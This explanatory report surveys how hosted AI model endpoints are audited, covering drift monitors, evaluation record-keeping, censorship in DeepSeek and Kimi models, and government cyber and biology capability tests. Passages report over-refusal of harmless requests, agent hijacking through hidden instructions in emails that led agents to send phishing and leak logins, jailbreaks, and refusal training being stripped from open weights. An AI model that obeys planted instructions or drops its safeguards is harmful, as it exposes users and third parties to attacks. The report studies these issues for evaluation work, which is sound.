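Hardware attestation requires far more from a provider than returning log probabilities. The provider needs suitable hardware, a service that sends attestations to customers, and inference software that outsiders can inspect, since they can't learn what secret code does from its fingerprint. Customers also need a trustworthy source for the official fingerprints, and they have to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider. A mathematical proof that the computation was correct would remove the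 need to trust the manufacturer, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image classifier.

Attestation proves which program ran, but that program can still be faulty. The version of vLLM that lost most of Kimi K2's tool calls could have produced a valid attestation, because it was running the official weights.

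## Repeated measurement of endpoints over time

A provider can change an endpoint without changing its name, so a test result may stop being true soon after publication. Testers can detect such changes by repeatedly sending the endpoint the same prompts and comparing the new answers with the old ones. Unlike a comparison with the official weights, this doesn't require testers to run the model themselves, so it is practical even for the largest models. But an endpoint that has served the wrong model from the start will pass as long as it never changes.

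### How results go out of date

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes version drift from product drift. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but serves it differently, for example by altering filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model behind the name.

Facchini asked models to decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, then tried to repeat the test a year later. Of the four models tested in September 2025, two had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth was still offered under the same name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect was about four-fifths as large.

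Product drift also affects open-weight models. According to Together AI's documentation, the company redirects requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many weights. When a new version behaves very differently, Together gives customers two weeks to switch before it withdraws the old one, instead of redirecting requests automatically.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, but the name has referred to several versions over that time. They examined the public documentation of nine developers that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered model names, but only two published a central list of the versions that their general names currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to link a response to the exact version that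 the developer had evaluated. They also examined seven hosting services, whose main gaps were incomplete disclosure of quantisation and of changes to hosted models.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) brought the problem to wide attention. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. In the first draft, which Futurism's *Model Behavior* quoted, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

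Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version could really do the task, so accuracy fell because GPT-4's usual guess had changed. The study had also marked code as a failure if the model added other text around it, without checking whether the code was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study had shown a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability.

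Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The March version was therefore doing more than guessing on this set. The two groups probably disagreed because they tested different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, while the revised set included easy cases such as even numbers.

The June version also no longer worked through the problem when asked to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. When the researchers did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, even the March version scored 59.6%. Much of the fall therefore came from the missing reasoning, which a different prompt might have restored. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can break an app as badly as a loss of ability.

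The study is evidence of how much an update can change a model. It doesn't show that OpenAI hid an update, because the company offered both versions under separate dated names.

### Tracking log probabilities

Running full benchmarks often enough to catch every change is expensive. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

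Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper method for endpoints that return log probabilities. They send the single letter "x" and request one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. These numbers fluctuate between identical requests because of batching and differences in hardware, so the method averages them over many requests. If aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the earlier period, bᵢ the average in the later one, and m the number of tokens, then

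distance = (1/m) × Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Suppose two tokens had averages of −0.50 and −1.20 last week and have −0.58 and −1.10 today. The distance is (0.08 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.09. A permutation test checks whether this exceeds the usual fluctuation.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 290 altered copies of five small models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. They compared the methods by AUC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen altered copy higher than an unaltered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.92, while the test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, which compares whole answers, had an AUC of 0.67. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $146 with the whole-answer test.

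The main limitation is that only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that responded returned log probabilities. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, of which 34 affected open-weight models. This is partly because most of the sample was open-weight models, but their hosts also had a higher rate of changes, about 1.1 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Azure together.

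Some of these changes may have been trivial. On one endpoint from Chutes, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider had only changed how it converted tokens to text. The researchers asked four providers about earlier changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

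### Prompts with nearly tied answers

Most endpoints return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking). The method uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens of the response are almost tied.

These prompts are sensitive because a low temperature magnifies small differences in the model's raw scores. If d is the gap between the scores of the top two tokens, and no other token has a realistic chance, the probability of the leading token at temperature T is

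P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

Suppose an update widens the gap by 0.02, which is a tiny change.

| Gap before the update | Temperature | P before | P after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tied) | 1 | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| 0 (tied) | 0.01 | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| 2 (clear favourite) | 1 | 88.1% | 88.3% |
| 2 (clear favourite) | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |

To detect the change from 50.0% to 50.5% with 80% power, a tester would need roughly 150,000 answers from before the update and as many from after it. Detecting the change from 50.0% to 88.1% would take about 20 from each period. On the prompt with a clear favourite, lowering the temperature hides the change completely, because the model gives the same token every time.

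Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With two candidate tokens, the evidence in each answer is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (δ/T)²

where p is the probability of the leading token and δ is the small change in the gap. As T falls, the second factor grows. If the tokens are tied, p stays at 0.5 and the evidence grows without limit. If they are not, p(1 − p) shrinks even faster than the second factor grows, and the evidence disappears.

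Even at temperature 0, rounding differences tip a near-tie one way or the other, so the endpoint still gives a mix of answers.

B3IT finds suitable prompts by trial and error. It sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature, and keeps five that produced more than one answer. It then samples each of the five 50 times to record the normal mix. Each later check takes only three samples per prompt, or 15 requests in all, and compares the new mix q with the normal mix p using the total variation distance:

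distance = ½ × Σ |p − q|

If an endpoint normally returns A half the time and B half the time, new answers of A, A and B are at a distance of 0.17 from that mix, and three As are at a distance of 0.5. An unchanged endpoint would still give three identical answers a quarter of the time, so B3IT averages the distance over the five prompts.

In controlled tests on altered copies of nine models with up to 9 billion weights, B3IT had an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best earlier text-only method had an AUC of 0.88 but cost $67 a year, about 30 times as much. At $2.20 a year, the best earlier method reached only 0.61. B3IT had an AUC of 0.87 even for copies fine-tuned on a single example. None of the altered copies were quantised, however, so these figures do not show how well B3IT detects quantisation, the change that customers most often suspect.

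The researchers then searched for near-ties on 131 commercial endpoints from 34 providers. They found at least one near-tie on 78% of the endpoints, although some reasoning models needed extra tokens for every request. The method could not work on Amazon's two gpt-oss endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning and therefore its first token.

The researchers had already monitored a smaller group of 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four, which excluded brief fluctuations. Eight endpoints met this rule. One was Together's Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and the company's public changelog confirmed the switch to the 14-billion-weight model. Two others served DeepSeek V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, and the researchers suggest that these switched to V3.1. They cite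 Together's decision to redirect its own customers to that version around the same time, which is weak evidence about two other companies. The causes of the other five changes are unknown.

### Stability Monitor

Near-tied prompts for one model are rarely near-tied for another, so a tester may have to search for new ones after a change. Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoids this by using the same ordinary prompts for every endpoint. Each measurement, or fingerprint, takes 800 short requests. The program turns every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. For each prompt, it then compares the baseline answers X with the new answers Y using the energy distance:

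E = 2 × (mean distance between X and Y) − (mean distance within X) − (mean distance within Y)

Like the distance Gao, Liang and Guestrin use, E is close to zero if the endpoint has not changed. The program sums E over all prompts and computes a p-value with a permutation test.

An hourly test with a false-alarm rate of 5% would flag an unchanged endpoint about once a day. To avoid this, Stability Monitor combines the p-values from successive fingerprints using e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. In that case, the chance of a value of 20 or more is at most 5%. The program can therefore check the accumulated evidence after every fingerprint without the false alarms adding up. When the evidence crosses a set threshold, the program records a change and starts again with the latest fingerprint as its baseline.

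Leshin and colleagues tested this on a model they hosted themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour. The next fingerprint detected a switch from Qwen to Llama, an upgrade to a newer Qwen version, a move from 16-bit to 8-bit precision, and a change of engine from vLLM to Transformers. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect, or 14,400 requests. An alarm does not always mean that the weights have changed, since the change of engine triggered one while the weights stayed the same.

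The program found large differences between providers' live endpoints for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2. In November 2025, it flagged a change in almost every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint and in none of Moonshot's own. However, in Moonshot's tool-call test that month, DeepInfra met the threshold for agreement with Moonshot's service and all its tool calls were valid, so that test gave no sign that its changing answers were bad. Leshin and colleagues note that a provider may spread requests across different kinds of machine, which could make an endpoint permanently unstable.

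They also compared the providers with one another over two days. Each provider's fingerprints were closest to others from the same provider, so the program could tell which company was serving the model. To find outliers, they measured how far each provider's answers were from the combined answers of all the others, then divided that distance by the median provider's. A ratio of 2 means twice the median distance.

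### Token Arena's fidelity score

Token Arena compares endpoints with the developer's own service every week. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, use 1,024 fixed prompts at temperature 0 and define fidelity as

F = 100 × (1 − D/Z)

Here D is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two services' token probabilities, and Z is a scaling constant. They call an endpoint faithful if it scores at least 99.5, drifted if it scores from 95 to 99.5, and quantised or modified if it scores below 95.

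The score requires token probabilities from both services, which most endpoints don't provide. Text generated at temperature 0 is a poor substitute because it shows only which token was most probable at each step. If the developer doesn't sell access to the model, Token Arena uses the full-precision endpoint it considers most faithful as the reference. Any change to the reference shifts the scores of all the endpoints compared with it.

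For gpt-oss-120b, 13 endpoints labelled as 16-bit had an average fidelity of 99.7, while six with "FP8", "Turbo" or similar labels averaged 92.1 and scored 9 points lower on AIME 2025. Gao, Wang and Yu conclude that the fidelity score can reveal undisclosed quantisation. The comparison only partly supports this, because the labels already distinguished the two groups. OpenAI also published most of this model's weights in a 4-bit format, so a 16-bit endpoint is not necessarily closer to the official model. Accuracy on AIME 2025 ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, far below the 93.3% that Artificial Analysis measured on several hosts at high reasoning effort, so the settings may also have affected the comparison.

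### Cause and quality

None of these monitors can show why an endpoint changed. When Stability Monitor flagged Parasail's endpoint in December 2025, the company said a machine had failed and it had moved to another hardware supplier. A deliberate switch to a cheaper model could have triggered the same alarm. Only the provider's records or an admission could establish intent.

The monitors also can't measure whether answers have become better or worse, because that requires questions with known answers. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result changed. If the endpoint is no worse than before, a changed result is no more likely to go from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

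Suppose an endpoint answers the same 1,000 questions before and after an alarm. Twenty results go from right to wrong and ten go from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by one percentage point. If both directions were equally likely, at least 20 of the 30 changes would be for the worse about 4.9% of the time, which is just under the usual 5% threshold for evidence of a decline. Comparing the two average scores as if they came from different questions would probably miss this decline.

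It therefore makes sense to run a cheap monitor continuously and repeat the benchmark after an alarm. Facchini similarly recommends that changes to the model, rather than a fixed schedule, trigger new official audits. However, a monitor that checks only the first token may miss a change that affects only long answers, such as a lower output cap, so testers should occasionally repeat the benchmark even without an alarm.

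### What to record

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that an evaluation is reusable only if later readers can establish which system it covered. Reports of ordinary software flaws can name an exact version of a program, but a hosted model's name is too vague to identify the version tested. If someone repeats an old test and gets a different result, they can't tell whether the original was wrong, their method differs or the service has changed.

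Even detailed labels from a provider may not solve this. OpenAI's older interface returns a "system_fingerprint" with each response, which is supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected fingerprints from 69,600 responses over two months in 2026, using six model names and keeping the prompt and settings the same. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and the most common one never accounted for more than 18.8% of responses. Four of the six names referred to dated versions. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the label covers, so a new fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean different weights or different answers, but evaluators can't use the label to find the same system again.

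Abraham and Bucknall point out that fixing the random seed or setting the temperature to 0 can reduce variation within one version, but cannot guarantee that the provider will still serve that version later.

Ristea and Mavroudis cite research calling for records of model versions, configurations, prompts and execution traces. A useful record for a hosted open-weight model would contain at least the following.

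| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Provider and exact endpoint, with substitutes turned off | A router may otherwise use several companies |
| Model name requested and returned, with the time of each request | The provider may later attach the name to another model |
| Full request, including system prompt, tools, decoding settings, reasoning effort and output cap | Defaults can change |
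| Raw responses, token counts, errors and timeouts | Others can grade the answers again and look for truncation |
| Versions of the scaffold, answer extractor and grader | These can change the score even if the endpoint does not |
| Answers to a fixed set of monitoring prompts before and after the test | They can reveal a change during the test or since |

*ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, follows part of this advice. It lists the exact model name, provider and collection dates for each hosted model, and the serving configuration for an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B. Together retired its DeepSeek-V3 endpoint before a repeat test, but the researchers had recorded which version it served and could find the same one through OpenRouter. However, they list the provider for the repeat test only as OpenRouter, which does not identify the company that ran the model.

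A provider could recognise public monitoring prompts, as it could Moonshot's published tool-call requests. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping a second set private and replacing it from time to time. If results change only on the private prompts, the provider may have adapted to the public ones.

An outside tester cannot record what a provider does not disclose, so Facchini wants every response to identify the model version that produced it. With open weights, evaluators can also run part of the test on a downloaded copy and publish the engine version, the settings, and the files' cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the files do. Others can then repeat that part even after the provider has withdrawn the endpoint.

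## Tests of refusals, censorship and dangerous capability

A hosted app may refuse a request for several reasons. Suppose someone planning a trip to Beijing asks the travel app what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the app replies that it can't discuss the subject. Moonshot may have trained the model to refuse. The app's developer may have written a system prompt that limits the model to travel questions. Or the provider may filter prompts or responses that mention the topic. The user sees the same reply in each case, so a single test of the hosted app cannot identify the cause.

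The cause matters because only a trained refusal comes with the downloaded weights.

### Separating trained refusals from filters

Testers can narrow down the cause by sending the same prompts to the hosted service and to a reference deployment with no system prompt.

| Official weights | Hosted service | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuses | Training, though the service may have a filter too |
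| Answer | Refuses | A filter, a hidden system prompt or different weights |
| Refuse | Answers | A hidden system prompt or different weights |
| Answer | Answers | Nothing blocks the request |

Testers should send each prompt several times to both the weights and the service, then compare refusal rates. If the weights refuse a question in two of ten attempts and the service refuses it in all ten, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

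*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models through OpenRouter on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. Some sensitive prompts to Qwen3 Max returned an HTTP 400 error, the code a server sends when it rejects a request. A language model only produces text, so other software must have sent the error. The researchers infer that a filter blocked these prompts before they reached the model, but they acknowledge that a study run entirely through hosted services may not fully separate the effects of filtering from those of training. A test script that discards failed requests would miss this kind of censorship.

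### Censorship in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is trained to refuse some requests, and DeepSeek's official app adds filters. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the app monitors prompts and answers, and interrupts or overwrites answers on politically sensitive topics. Overwriting requires software outside the model, because a model cannot delete tokens it has already produced.

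Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report in *R1dacted* that R1 also censors when people run the weights privately. They first had to distinguish political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. An existing set of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive in China was a poor test because many were harmful requests that most models would decline. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of the prompts.

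The researchers therefore built their own set. They took topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed every question that any of three other models flagged as unsafe, then kept only those that R1 censored. This left about 10,030 prompts, all in English.

R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China on 97.3% of these prompts and refused outright on the other 2.7%. One stock answer, to a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, was that Taiwan had always been part of China. R1 skipped its usual reasoning in both kinds of response. The set contains only prompts that R1 censored, so these percentages describe how it censors but not how often. A test that looks for phrases such as "I cannot answer" would probably miss nearly all of this censorship, because it would count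 the stock replies as answers.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another pattern, in which R1 reasons about a sensitive subject and then leaves it out of the answer. The researchers counted relevant keywords for 99 frequently censored topics and found more in the reasoning than in the answer in nearly every case. This is weaker evidence, because the reasoning is often much longer than the answer and would contain more keywords anyway. The pattern doesn't conflict with the findings of Naseh and colleagues, who counted a response as censored only if it contained no reasoning.

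Neither result measures how much DeepSeek's filters add to the effect of training. The China Media Project (2025) came closer to the paired design by testing R1 on its own computers, on Hugging Face's servers and in DeepSeek's interface. But the local copies were "uncensored" versions that other people had modified, so a difference between them and DeepSeek's interface could come from the modified weights as well as from a filter.

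Modified versions of open-weight models are common because anyone can retrain the weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes groups that trained R1 on factual answers to questions on which it had been censored. The new versions refused fewer political questions and kept their reasoning ability. If a provider offered one of them as plain "R1", the model would seem less censored than the official one.

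### CAISI on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an updated R1) and V3.1. It found that these models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

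CAISI ran the weights itself rather than using DeepSeek's service, according to Ticong. The censorship it measured must therefore come from training. Users of DeepSeek's app may encounter more censorship, because CAISI did not test the app's filters.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads during a task, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow the attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' login details. When given a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals), R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

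In the announcement, the US Commerce Secretary called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The government has instructed CAISI to look for foreign influence in such models, so it is not a neutral party. But the DeepSeek weights are public, so other groups can run similar tests.

CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. CAISI asked the model politically sensitive questions in four languages and calculated the average share of the party's talking points that it agreed with. The score was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and censorship was minimal in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, the model was about as censored as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. These scores are not comparable with those from September because CAISI had expanded its question set.

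An English-only test would have missed most of this censorship. Other testers use several languages for the same reason. A later article from the China Media Project (2025) reports that SpeechMap.ai asked Chinese models 50 questions in English, Chinese and Finnish, with Finnish as a control. An AI model sorted the answers into complete, evasive and denied. The test needs the "evasive" category because a model can avoid a question without refusing it.

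CAISI's summary of the Kimi evaluation does not specify who hosted the model. It refers readers to the DeepSeek report for its methods, which suggests that CAISI again ran the weights itself. If CAISI used Moonshot's service, a filter for Chinese text could explain part of the difference between languages.

### CAISI on GLM-5.2's safeguards

CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 is much clearer about how CAISI accessed the model. CAISI ran the weights itself in FP8 and cautioned that hosted services might differ, particularly on security and safeguards.

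GLM-5.2 did better on security than earlier Chinese models. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

In CAISI's tests, the model refused most of 30 requests for hacking help that clearly stated a malicious purpose. But it never refused when given ten tasks that involved building working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when the request isn't openly malicious. Security researchers also build exploits to test their own systems, so a model that refused all such tasks would be less useful to defenders.

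GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models and much more often than American ones. However, CAISI tested the American models with their outside filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had none. The test fairly compares what the public can get from an American service with what they can get from a self-hosted GLM-5.2. It does not show that American companies trained the models themselves to refuse more, because the filters may have stopped many of the requests.

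### The UK study of cyber capability

Refusals also complicate capability tests, because a model that refuses a hacking task gets no credit even if it could have completed it. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 tasks and solves 40 of the other 70. Its score is 40%, but if it could have solved the refused tasks at the same rate, it would have scored about 57% without refusals.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, published a study of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Refusals had little effect on the results. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but the institute could still test it.

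UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and breaking encryption. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 would require an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

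The institute also ran a longer test called "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Simulated attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
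| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

UK AISI estimated from these results that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind frontier closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 in CAISI's own cyber tests.

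The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated attack, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier for hacking, so it was more than seven months behind the frontier on that test. UK AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't follow a long plan.

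The models that GLM-5.2 matched were older than Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded, both in April 2026. The study therefore does not predict how soon open-weight models will catch up with these newer models.

UK AISI did not use the developers' own services for the open-weight models, and did not say whether it ran the weights itself or used outside providers. If it used outside providers, faults in their services could have lowered the scores. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

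The models differed much more in price than in ability. At the developers' list prices, a full run of the simulated attack would cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro, though more attempts help only if the model has some chance of succeeding.

### Kimi K3 before the weights were public

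Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models had done so in six or seven out of ten. With only ten runs, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing the attack doesn't mean the model could break into a well-protected company.

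The other test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and awards points for each stage of building an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's report two weeks earlier put GLM-5.2 at 21.4%. The institutes do not explain the change, but Kimi K3's score is higher than both figures. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running any code the attacker chooses, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

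The institutes ran only a selection of their tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They don't describe that setup or identify the host. Since the weights were not yet public, they probably used a hosted service, and could not run the usual comparison with a copy of the official files. Outsiders cannot confirm that the tested model was identical to the one Moonshot later published, or that the service used the best settings. The institutes' estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than their estimates for other models because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

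Their finding on safeguards depends less on the unknown setup. Kimi K3 attempted both the exploits and the simulated attack, and its safeguards did not stop it. When a hosted model complies, neither the weights nor the service blocked the request. A permissive system prompt could have made the hosted copy more compliant than the weights alone, but anyone who downloads the weights can write one too.

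### Why published weights can do more than a hosted test reveals

A hosted test measures one version of a model behind one company's software. People who have the weights can choose their own software and train the model further, and some changes will make it more capable or less likely to refuse. Let s(m) be the score of the weights after a modification m, with s(0) for the published version. Ignoring chance and any extra tools that a provider adds,

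hosted score ≤ s(0) ≤ highest s(m) over all possible modifications

A hosted test estimates the quantity on the left, but the risk of publishing the weights depends on the one on the right. Testers who run the official weights can estimate only the middle quantity. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 without its trained refusals, so it calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

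A developer also can't recall the weights after release. UK AISI notes that companies with closed models can monitor customers, ban them, or improve a filter after someone finds a weakness, while copies of open weights remain available on private machines. Refusal training comes with the weights, but users can often reverse it easily.

Testing before publication is therefore more valuable than testing afterwards. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company planned to use the time to test and strengthen its controls. Controls on Z.ai's own service will not protect against someone who runs the weights elsewhere, but the delay gives defenders a little more time.

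### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company acted as an attacker with technical skill, good data and a large computing budget. It trained private versions of the model to comply with unsafe requests, and gave one extra training in biology and another in cybersecurity. It then tested whether either reached "High" capability, as defined in its own risk framework.

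Neither did, according to OpenAI. In cybersecurity, the modified model performed about as well as o3, an earlier closed model. It was stronger in biology, where it did well on written questions but fell short at finding errors in complex laboratory procedures. One error-finding test used 52 procedures that scientists had written from their own experience, with three questions on each. OpenAI set the threshold at 36.4%, the score of a human expert at the 80th percentile, and every model scored below it.

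OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what was already available. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the modified gpt-oss-120b. The comparison put the other models at a disadvantage, because OpenAI had not trained them for the tests or let them browse the web, so the conclusion that gpt-oss added little is probably safe. But that conclusion covers only the risk added by one release. If each developer compares its model with the previous open one, the total risk can still grow with every release.

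Outside experts from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and elsewhere reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. SecureBio also tested the modified model and found that it generally did better than unmodified DeepSeek R1-0528 but worse than o3.

This is much better evidence about the risk of open weights than any test of a hosted endpoint, but it doesn't set an upper limit on that risk. OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning and used the methods and data it had in 2025, while people who download the weights can also use methods invented later. OpenAI also chose the tests and the threshold, and had a product to release. The exercise is expensive, and few outside evaluators could repeat it on a model the size of Kimi K3.

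### When tests of bare weights overstate the risk

Conversely, results from testing the weights may not hold for every service that uses them. Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests, and a provider's filter blocks 90% of the harmful answers. Users of that service would then get harmful answers to only 2% of such requests. A hospital or school choosing a service needs the 2% figure. If a government is worried about people running the model themselves, it needs to know the 20% figure and how much higher that rate could go.

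OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss model card that companies hosting the models may need to add protections like those around OpenAI's own products. Two providers of the same weights can therefore differ greatly in safety, even if they score equally on GPQA Diamond.

For capability tests, the British and American institutes switched off the American models' external filters so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Members of the public cannot normally do this, so the scores overstate what an ordinary customer could get from those services.

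### Over-refusal and the Safety Index

A filter or a cautious model can also block harmless requests. For example, it might block a question about how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill". If testers counted only refusals of harmful requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

Over-refusal benchmarks therefore use two sets of prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes 450 prompts that pair harmless questions that sound dangerous with similar ones that are unsafe. It lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes a benchmark of about 80,000 prompts and presents 26 models' answers to a small public subset. A program marks an answer as a refusal if it contains certain phrases. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it can mistake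 an apology followed by a full answer for a refusal, and it would miss a stock answer like those from R1.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a broader measure, the Safety Index, on 1 December. The index combines versions of four public benchmarks, including OR-Bench, with a new test of whether refusals withstand common attempts to get around them. For each type of harm, it measures the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers. The score is a mean of the two shares, weighted toward refusals.

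The table shows how such a score works, using invented models and counting refusals twice as much as harmless answers. The actual weighting may differ.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 |
| Cautious | 95% | 60% | 83 |
| Balanced | 85% | 95% | 88 |

The balanced model has the highest score, but it complies with three times as many harmful requests as the cautious model. Someone worried mainly about catastrophic misuse might reasonably prefer the cautious model, so the two rates are more informative than the combined score.

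The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or the abuse of children. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement. A model could therefore get a high score even if it repeats government talking points about Taiwan.

Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models itself without safety filters, but tests proprietary models through their developers' own services. It chose this set-up to simulate what a motivated person could get from each model. The ranking is useful for that purpose, since such a person could run the open weights without a filter. It is less useful to a customer choosing a host for Kimi K3, because the host's filter could raise the refusal rate on harmful requests and also block harmless ones. The customer would have to run harmful and harmless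 prompts on that host's endpoint to measure these effects.
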